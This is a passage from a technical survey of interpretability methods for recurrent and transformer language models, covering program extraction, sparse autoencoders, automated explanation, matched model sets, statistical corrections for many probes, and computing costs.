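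3. Translate the hidden states into whole numbers or bits. If a one-dimensional state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Make a table of how these numbers change at each step, and search for the simplest formula that reproduces it.

For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits. In its formulas, the first bit becomes 1 if an odd number of the two current digits and the second bit's previous value are 1. The second bit becomes 1 if at least two of those three are 1. This is ordinary addition with carrying, and the second bit is the carry, which MIPS found without being told to look for one.

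Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and counted a task as solved only if the Python program was right every time. MIPS solved 32. The table gives examples.

| Kind of task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | adding binary numbers; parity of all bits so far | whether brackets balance; whether the sequence is a palindrome |
| Running values | sum of all numbers; sum of the last two to seven | minimum or maximum so far; count of even numbers |
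| Remainders | sum modulo 3 | sum modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 |
| Simulated motion | gravity; a spring | a magnetic field |

The benchmark includes only tasks that the networks learned perfectly, so the failures came from the extraction. In some networks, noise put a few wrong entries in the table, and the search found no formula that fitted it. In others, such as those that tracked which number was most frequent, the hidden state seemed to use continuous values that do not reduce to whole numbers. Michaud and colleagues report that many of the failures were narrow.

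A correct program can also be unreadable. The program for summing the last five numbers was full of constants such as 198 and 483 without simplification. After simplification, it kept the last five numbers and added them.

Whole numbers tended to lie along straight directions in the hidden state, where a linear probe can find them, but bits were not always arranged so regularly. Linear probes are therefore safer for counts and totals than for combinations of yes-or-no variables.

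MIPS is the most complete automation of diagnostic classification so far, since it proposes the variables, their update rules and the output rule together. Its programs also give a value for every variable at every step, which could serve as targets for probes on other networks that learned the same task. But MIPS is far from working on language models. A language model never predicts every word correctly, so a program can't be checked against a perfect score. MIPS also looks for the smallest network that works and analyses that one, whereas a survey has to take models as they are. The largest hidden state it needed had 81 units.

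Even its method for bits would not scale, because it tries every way of matching clusters to combinations of bits. There are 24 such matchings for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four.

### Features without labels

For large models, researchers have mostly given up on extracting the whole algorithm and search only for the variables. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), it computes

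z = f(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

where h is the activation vector, z contains one number for each feature, and f and g are simple fixed functions. There are many more features than numbers in h. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most of z at zero, either through a penalty on the size of z or by keeping only the k largest values (the TopK method).

Suppose h = (3, 4) and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two together can reproduce h with strengths 3 and 4, but the third can reproduce it alone with strength 5. A sparse autoencoder is trained to favour the solution with one feature, on the assumption that a network represents a concept by a single direction.

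Training the autoencoder requires no labels. Researchers run the frozen model over ordinary text, record its activations and train the autoencoder on them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), training on up to 50 million activation vectors took less than an hour on one graphics processor, though later autoencoders are much larger. To interpret a feature, researchers read the passages where it is most active. If it responds to words like "often" and "sometimes", they have a new hypothesis, that the model represents how often things happen.

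### Whether the features make better probes

If these features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe should be easier to fit to a few of them than to the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on two transformers, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 113 yes-or-no datasets, such as one on whether a headline had appeared on the front page.

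For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a linear probe to them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. To avoid choosing methods by their test scores, they used validation data to pick the best method for each dataset, then checked whether the test score improved when the autoencoder probes were among the options.

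With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probe was the chosen method for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including it lowered the average score slightly. The researchers expected it to help in harder conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped up to half of the labels. The autoencoders brought no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, for instance in language, plain logistic regression usually did better.

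All 113 properties already had labels, so the study shows that the features are no better for testing existing hypotheses. It does not test whether they suggest good new ones. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are suited to discovering unknown concepts and urges researchers to use them for that. Kantamneni and colleagues also looked at some uses of this kind, such as spotting misleading patterns and wrong labels in a dataset. The features helped, but simpler methods found the same problems.

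### Different features from the same data

A search for hypotheses would be more convincing if it gave the same results when repeated. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and text, in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a partner in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared the weights that detect it or the weights that write it back, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

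Autoencoders trained on the small transformer Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their features, and those trained on Llama 3 8B, which were also larger, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so each autoencoder misses some hypotheses that another would have suggested. Longer training increased the overlap, and autoencoders with a penalty on the size of z agreed more than those with TopK. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations but not a complete list of what the model uses. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) raises a related doubt, reporting that when researchers changed the meaning of a text in controlled ways, the changes in the set of active features did not match the changes in meaning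 that people perceive.

Comparing models by their autoencoder features is therefore risky. If an autoencoder for one model has a feature for frequency adverbs and an autoencoder for another does not, the second model may still represent those adverbs. A safer method is to treat the feature as a hypothesis to test, write labels for it and fit an ordinary probe to each model.

### Autoencoders for recurrent models

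Ready-made autoencoders exist for only a few models. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used a public one for a 70-million-parameter Pythia, but its researchers had to train their own for the smallest Mamba. The Pythia autoencoder has 32,768 features and the Mamba one has 12,288, so a difference in how the models group concepts could come from the autoencoders. *Towards Universality* (2024) also compared Mamba with a transformer and found that most features had a close counterpart in the other model. Its researchers caution that an autoencoder recovers only some of a model's features, and that the rarer ones it misses may differ more.

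Crosscoders are a variant of sparse autoencoders that learn one list of features for two models at once, which could help generate hypotheses about how the models differ. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained them on 100 million pairs of activations and used steering to check the features that seemed relevant to the models' behaviour. Its two main comparisons were between transformers. The method needs only activations from both models on the same tokens, so comparing a transformer with a recurrent model would be a natural next step.

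None of this applies to the recurrent state. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) presents an autoencoder designed for it. Its features for Gated DeltaNet have the form v wᵀ, like the product of value and key that each token adds to the state. For a head with a 128 × 128 state, each feature therefore takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384. Because of this form, a feature can also replace something the model has written to the state.

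Young checks the features with that substitution. At a position where a feature is active, he removes what the model wrote into the state, inserts the feature in its place and lets the model continue. If the feature captures what the model wrote, the final predictions should stay closer to the originals than they would after a deletion alone. The table shows how often they did. If the feature were no better than a deletion, the expected rate would be about 50%.

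| Model | Feature beats deletion |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet hybrid) | 92.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet hybrid) | 48% |
| Mamba-2-370M | 88.1% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | 45.3% |

The result for the smallest Qwen comes from one head in each of three layers, and each of the other results comes from a single head. In that Qwen model, the other active heads of the middle layer also did well, averaging 89.3%. Random features did worse than deletion, so the effect depends on the particular features.

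The failure on the larger Qwen model occurred even though the autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately there than in the small one. Low reconstruction error evidently does not guarantee that the features match what the model writes, so it is a poor check on an automatic search when used alone.

Young also derived a formula for how much a feature in the state should change the score (logit) of a later token:

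change ≈ G × (w · q) × (v · u)

G is the fraction that survives the forget gates in between, q is the later token's query, and u contains the output weights for the predicted word. The formula explained 98% of the variation in the measured changes for the features tested in the small Qwen model, but failed completely on Mamba-2 and the larger Qwen. Young also used it to choose a direction to write into the state. When he wrote that direction at three consecutive positions, one group of words, which the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th, appeared in every continuation, up from a third. The rate across all four groups of words was 25%, so the edit produced none of the words in the other three.

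Some features suggest hypotheses about what a state records. One is active at punctuation next to list numbers, and another on parts of proper nouns the text has just introduced. But the features are even less reproducible than those of ordinary autoencoders. Fewer than 1% recurred when Young trained from another random start, though his threshold for a match was stricter, at 0.9. The same experiments show that a useful feature may be absent. In the larger Qwen model, amplifying features for the ends of sentences reduced the number of line breaks by a third, but amplifying those for proper nouns had no effect on capitalised words, apparently because no feature in that head picked out proper nouns clearly.

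### Language models that explain and propose

An autoencoder produces thousands of unnamed features, too many for people to read examples of each. Researchers therefore have a language model read the examples and describe each feature. To score a description, they show a language model new passages and ask it which ones should activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose did this for all the features of two autoencoders, using 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62. Features that recurred in more autoencoders tended to get better scores.

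A good score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but not that the model has learned the concept or uses it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a study titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Descriptions, like probes, therefore need a comparison with an untrained network.

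Kantamneni and colleagues tried using such descriptions to repair probes. One probe had to detect the phrase "living room" and did badly when the language of the text changed. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe the eight autoencoder features the probe relied on, then had OpenAI's o1 rank them by relevance. o1 ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a feature for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top feature raised the score on the changed text by 0.024, and on a second task by 0.052. For a third task, they concluded that the probe needed all eight features. The language model's ranking therefore helped a little, but only by choosing among features the autoencoder had already found.

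An agent can go further if it chooses its own experiments. *FIND* (2023), an early benchmark for this, gives the system a function that the researchers understand but the system does not. The system picks inputs, such as the names of countries, observes the outputs and describes the function. A program can compare this description with the truth, or use it to predict the function's outputs. Researchers have no known correct description of a real network to check against, so the benchmark is valuable for calibrating an agent before anyone relies on it. *FIND* concluded that language models alone were unlikely to automate even high-level interpretation robustly. Models have improved enormously since then, so this result is now a baseline and doesn't show what current agents can do.

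Michaud and colleagues measured something similar by testing GPT-4 Turbo on their 62 tasks. The model was given examples of input and output, and had three attempts per task to propose a formula and turn it into Python. It solved 30 tasks, while MIPS solved 32. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS did not, and neither solved 19. GPT-4 Turbo is a model from early 2024, and a current one would probably solve more.

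However, GPT-4 Turbo was describing the task rather than the network. An agent that sees only answers cannot tell whether a GRU uses the recursive or the cumulative strategy for arithmetic. It could still list both strategies and write a program that computes the targets for each, and ordinary probes would then be used to decide between them. This division of labour suits diagnostic classification because a bad proposal leads only to a failed probe, provided that the checks are strict enough to reject it.

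More recent systems combine these ideas. The critical survey lists SAGE, an agent for explaining autoencoder features. Barez and colleagues review automated interpretability agents as a tool for safety work. They also review LatentQA, in which researchers fine-tune a language model to answer questions about activations in plain words. A researcher could then ask an open question about a hidden state instead of fitting a probe for each possible answer. The answer would still be a hypothesis to test with a probe or an intervention, since a fluent description can be wrong.

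A recurrent model's state is also harder to describe automatically. Models that describe activations take in vectors like those in a transformer's residual stream. A recurrent model's layer outputs have the same form, but its state is a set of matrices, which a describing model would first have to learn to process.

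## What a programme of many hypotheses and many models would need

Probing does not supply comparable models to test hypotheses on or a way to decide which positive results to believe, so researchers would still need both even if an agent could propose thousands of good hypotheses.

### Models that differ only in design

To attribute a difference in probe scores to recurrence, researchers need models that share their training text, size and tokenizer, with several training runs of each design. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) explains why published hybrids rarely qualify. Their developers trained and evaluated them differently and often released no checkpoints (saved model weights), so the paper's researchers had to retrain every model from scratch.

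Four open sets of models come closest to what such a programme needs. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) presents the 18 Parc models, six runs each of a Pythia transformer, Mamba and RWKV-4, all trained on the same text in the same order. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers 72 models trained for release, with six recurrent designs used alone and mixed with attention in four proportions. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the hybrid counterpart to Olmo 3. The transformers released with *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) are the best source of repeated runs of one design.

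| Set | Designs | Parameters | Training tokens | Runs per design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parc | transformer, Mamba, RWKV-4 | 130–169 million | 2.1 billion | 6 |
| Hybrid linear attention | six recurrent designs, their hybrids, a transformer | 340 million; 1.3 billion | 20 billion; 100 billion | about 1 |
| Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid | transformer, hybrid | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 1 |
| PolyPythias | transformer | 14–410 million | 300 billion | 10 |

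None of them is quite right. Parc has the best layout, but its training was very short. In PolyPythias, probe scores began to rise after about 2 billion tokens and approached their final values after about 20 billion, so the Parc runs may have stopped just as the networks were starting to encode what a probe would detect. Extending them would take little compute. Training needs roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a 160-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. At 100 trillion operations per second, one graphics processor would finish a run in about 53 hours and all 18 runs in about 40 days.

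Merrill and colleagues trained both Olmo models on the same number of tokens, but the hybrid learned faster and matched the other model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens. The hybrid is therefore the stronger model after equal training, and a higher probe score might reflect that rather than a different way of storing information. Comparing checkpoints with equal prediction loss, as well as checkpoints with equal training, would help distinguish these explanations. The released hybrid also lacks the explicit position signal that Olmo 3's attention layers use, because the developers removed it late in training. A probe for an answer's position, like that of Hoang and colleagues, should use a checkpoint from before the removal.

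Some suitable models exist but are not public. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports 48 runs of recurrent models with full recipes and results, but only the weights of its 16 transformers were cleared for release. Anyone who wants to probe the recurrent models has to train them again.

### How much runs of one design differ

PolyPythias provides the most direct evidence on whether one training run is representative of a model design. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs to the original Pythia run at each of five model sizes, changing the starting weights and the order of the training text. They then probed all fifty networks for seven properties, including parts of speech, grammatical links between words, and sentiment. Each probe took a weighted mixture of all the layers as input, and the fitting procedure penalised complex probes by their description length.

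The scores followed much the same path in every run. They also rose and levelled off similarly at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely stable, but they plot the spread between runs without giving a figure that others could use for planning.

Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters were exceptions. Their training loss spiked and their accuracy dropped. Someone who had trained only one model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting such a run.

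Runs with similar average scores can also disagree on individual items. On two sets of science questions, van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of the original run, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa settled at around 0.5, so runs with nearly the same accuracy often got different questions right. A programme should therefore save the probe's result for every example as well as the average.

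How far this applies to recurrent models is uncertain. In the Parc models, any two networks' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more from the 80th training step onwards, even when the networks had different designs. Michaelov and colleagues explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities using word frequency, short word sequences and similarity of meaning to the context, so much of the similarity between networks comes from simple sources. Networks can respond to all of these in the same way and still store grammatical number differently.

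PolyPythias also examined broad properties. In Jumelet and colleagues' LSTMs, monotonicity scores varied far more between runs in some environments than in others. The number of runs needed will depend on the hypothesis, and a programme would have to establish that number with a pilot of a few runs.

### Twenty-five models from five

A long list of models can contain much less evidence than its length suggests. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, tested whether a model's probe scores predict how well it will do after further training on tasks such as recognising paraphrases. They needed many models but started with five, so they trained four of them further on scrambled Wikipedia text and saved five damaged versions of each. This added 20 models to the original five, for a total of 25.

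Versions of the same model have a lot in common. On a task with pairs of questions from Quora, RoBERTa and its damaged versions all scored above 90%, while most of the other models scored around 80%. Any probe score that distinguishes RoBERTa from the rest will therefore predict the result on this task, whatever property the probe was meant to detect. Cross-validation, in which researchers fit the prediction on some models and test it on others, prevents this only if they hold out all versions of a model together.

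A standard formula for grouped samples shows how much is lost. If n models come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between members of a family, the sample contains about as much information about an average as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. For 24 models in four families of six, with ρ = 0.8 as an illustration, this gives 24 / 5 = 4.8.

Having many probe scores to choose from makes this problem worse. Zhu and colleagues had 84 scores, covering seven properties in twelve layers, and searched the 95,284 possible sets of three for the best set for each task. The best sets reduced the prediction error by 42–81% compared with random numbers, but with so many combinations and so few independent models, a good fit is easy to find by luck.

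Related models are still useful. The damaged versions are a good way to study damage, and repeated runs are the only way to measure variation between runs. But a claim about recurrent models in general needs evidence from several recurrent designs, not just ten runs of Mamba.

### What each hypothesis has to include

To test a hypothesis on any model, a program needs more than a set of labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in the field, recommends that researchers state in advance which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they will measure success. For probing, each hypothesis could come with a short record of these choices. The example concerns the type of bracket that must close next in a piece of code.

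| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | after each token, the type of the innermost open bracket: round, square, curly or none |
| Source of the labels | a short program with a stack |
| Texts | code from two independent collections |
| Rival hypothesis | the type of the last bracket to open, even if it has closed again |
| Controls | untrained copies; states of an unrelated automaton |
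| Predicted behaviour | swapping the encoded type changes which closing bracket the model prefers |

The rival matters because it needs no stack. After "( [ ]", the innermost open bracket is round, but the last one to open was square. The two hypotheses agree on many tokens in most code, so the record should also list the tokens on which they differ, and the program should score those separately. If both hypotheses fit equally well, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting both.

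Existing behavioural comparisons can supply the last row. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* found that Olmo Hybrid was better at tracking pronouns and entities, while Olmo 3 was better at choosing closing brackets. A probing programme could test whether the hybrid does worse on brackets because it encodes the bracket type less clearly or because it encodes the type but uses it less.

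### Correcting for thousands of tests

The title of *The Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using a standard analysis, they found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested a very large number of spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

A survey the size of Holmes has the same problem, since 208 datasets and 59 models give 12,272 tests. If no model encoded any of the properties and each test had a 5% chance of a false success, about 614 tests would succeed by chance. This is not a criticism of Holmes's results, because Holmes ranks models and does not count successes. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A result would then need a p-value below about 0.000004, and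 many real effects would fail the test.

Controlling the false discovery rate is usually a better choice. This means limiting the share of false results among those that pass, say to 5%. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with 0.05 × k / m, where m is the number of tests. Every result up to the last p-value below its threshold passes.

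Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030, 0.041 and five values above 0.05. The first four thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. The third p-value is below its threshold and no later one is, so three results pass. Five would pass without correction, and two would pass with Bonferroni. The basic guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. A version that holds for any dependence divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is about 10 for 12,272 tests.

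A statistical correction doesn't help if probes are compared with the wrong baseline. *The Dead Salmons* reports that probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT. Those results would have survived any reasonable correction. But the probes weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better than those on the random copies. The samples were small, at 1,000 and 500 sentences, and more data might have shown significant differences at more layers.

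The p-value in such a comparison is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of copies. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. *The Dead Salmons* points out that this is enough for a single test. It is not enough for a survey. With 100 copies, the smallest value is 0.0099, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could accept nothing among 12,272 tests unless at least 2,431 of them reached that minimum. With 999 copies, 246 would do. A cheaper option is to estimate the average and spread of the random scores from a few dozen copies and assume that they follow a bell curve, which researchers could check on a few properties with many more copies.

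The paper also suggests randomly rotating a layer's activations as a fast substitute for untrained copies. This would be useless for a plain linear probe, because fitting can rotate the probe's weights to match and get the same score.

### Separating runs from designs

A p-value for each pair does not answer the question most people would ask of the table, which is whether recurrent models encode certain properties better or worse than transformers. For that, researchers can fit a multilevel model, which divides each score into parts:

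score = average + property + design + (property × design) + run + (property × run) + error

The property term accounts for some properties being easier to read than others, and the design term accounts for some designs scoring higher on everything. The term of interest is property × design, which is large when, for example, Mamba does unusually badly at bracket types compared with its other scores. The two run terms measure how much of this could be due to chance variation between training runs. Estimating them requires several runs, and separating property × run from error requires fitting each probe more than once on different samples of text.

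The number of runs needed to compare two designs depends on how much runs of the same design vary. If s is the standard deviation between runs and each design has n runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is s × √(2/n). In Jumelet and colleagues' results, s was 1 point for negative determiners, so one run of each design gives a standard error of 1.4 points, and a difference of 5 points would be fairly convincing. For conditionals, s was 16 points, so six runs of each design still leave a standard error of 9.2 points, and reducing it to 2.5 would take 82 runs of each. For a property that varies this much, it makes more sense to report that runs disagree and find out why than to compare designs.

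Multilevel models also pool information across properties, which makes estimates for properties with few examples somewhat more precise. They cannot make up for having few designs. Three designs, as in Parc, are enough to compare those three, but they give almost no idea how much recurrent designs vary in general.

### What one battery would cost

The largest demands on computing time and storage depend on how often the text has to pass through the model and how much of the result researchers keep. The estimates below are for running the full Holmes battery on a model like Olmo Hybrid 7B, whose recurrent layers each have a state of 30 × 96 × 192 = 552,960 numbers. They start from Waldis and colleagues' six days of processing and two days of probing for a 70-billion-parameter model, and assume that running time is proportional to model size and vector length. They also assume about 4,000 numbers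 in a layer's output and two bytes per number.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| One pass of 70 million tokens through the model | 14 hours |
| 1,040 probes on one layer's output (208 datasets, five repetitions) | 1 day |
| Storing one layer's output at every token | 560 gigabytes |
| Storing one layer's state at every token | 77 terabytes |
| Storing one layer's state at the end of 100,000 sentences | 111 gigabytes |

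The probes take longer in total than the pass, but each takes only about a minute and a half, and they can run in parallel. Once the outputs are on disk, testing a new hypothesis about the same text takes a few minutes of computing, which is the main economic argument for testing many hypotheses on each model. The shortened FlashHolmes would reduce the whole battery to about an hour.

At the same rate, one probe on the whole state of a single layer (552,960 numbers) would take about three hours, and all 1,040 probes would take more than four months. A probe that reads each head with one query, as the layer itself does, would need only 96 + 192 = 288 weights per head.

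Another solution is to avoid storing the states. The difference-in-means probe that Li and Kim used needs only the average state for each class, so a program can update these averages while the model reads the text and discard each state after use. For 208 yes-or-no hypotheses, the averages for one layer take up less than a gigabyte. Scoring the probes requires a second pass through the text, but that is far easier to arrange than 77 terabytes of storage.

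Untrained copies are practical only for small models. A hundred passes would take about 58 days for a 7-billion-parameter model and 27 hours for one with 130 million. Repeated runs of one design can share the same untrained copies, so 300 would be enough for all 18 Parc models. It therefore makes sense to do the statistical groundwork on small models and use the large ones to check selected results.

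### Software

By 2020, software could handle much of the routine work. Jumelet (2020) presented *diagNNose*, an open-source library that ran the same experiments on LSTMs and transformers. It recorded hidden states and gate values for a collection of text and saved them to disk as it went, so researchers had to extract them only once. They could then select activations by sentence or word, fit probes, run control tasks alongside them and test agreement on the sentences of Lakretz and colleagues. A small configuration file described each experiment.

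Testing the same hypothesis about behaviour on different architectures was already easy. In a demonstration, Jumelet ran the agreement tests on the Gulordava LSTM and three transformers, changing only the model's name in the file to switch between them. On sentences such as "The women near John remember", where the subject is plural and the name between it and the verb is singular, the LSTM was right 68.9% of the time, BERT 88.4%, and DistilRoBERTa, a compressed model, only 32.4%.

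The library also dealt with the state a recurrent model starts from, which is easy to overlook. LSTM language models do better if they first read a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker than if they start from zeros. Researchers who choose different starting states may get different probe scores from the same network.

diagNNose predates the matrix-valued states of recent models. Open code for those models does exist. Wang and colleagues trained their hybrids with the flash-linear-attention library, and Merrill and colleagues published the training code for Olmo Hybrid. With either, a programmer can get at the recurrent state directly. The difficulty is that fast implementations process many tokens at once and avoid writing out the state after each one, which is a large part of why they are fast. To record states at chosen words, a tool has to stop there or run the model one token at a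 time, so the 14 hours in the table are a lower limit for work on states.

### Breadth or depth

Waldis and colleagues argue for breadth. The 274 probing studies they reviewed seldom cited one another, and only 16 had more than 200 citations from other work. They argue that the field needs to consolidate, and hope that a shared benchmark will stimulate it as ImageNet did computer vision. The comparison is a little generous, because a higher ImageNet score meant a better image classifier, while a higher probe score is not a goal in itself. Zhu and colleagues offer a more practical reason for breadth. Developers could use probe scores to predict how well a model will do after further training, and testing such predictions requires data from many models.

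The case for depth is that a probe can leave the explanation of its results undecided. *The Dead Salmons* argues that several incompatible explanations often fit the same measurements, and that better estimates of uncertainty do not resolve this. Researchers have to test the network further, usually through more specific interventions. If so, running one probe on 59 models can reproduce the same ambiguity in every model. Marco Baroni argued in a 2021 paper, which Zhu and colleagues cite, that linguistic analyses of networks have little to offer theoretical linguists unless they treat the networks as algorithmic theories of language. A table of scores does not specify an algorithm, whereas the study of the two number units came much closer to doing so.

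Close study also has weaknesses. *The Dead Salmons* cites evidence that the circuits researchers find can change with minor experimental choices, and exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. A study of one network also cannot show how common its mechanism is.

For recurrent models, a broad survey of small matched networks is a better starting point than a close study. The survey takes days of computing, while a close study takes months of a person's attention, and there is currently little to guide the choice of what to study closely. The survey would be most useful where it finds a property that varies more between designs than between runs of the same design. Researchers could then compare two networks instead of examining one alone. Bracket types are a promising candidate because designs are already known to behave differently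 on them. Interventions on the state of Olmo Hybrid could test whether its recurrent layers lose the type of an open bracket, or retain it without it affecting the choice of closing bracket.
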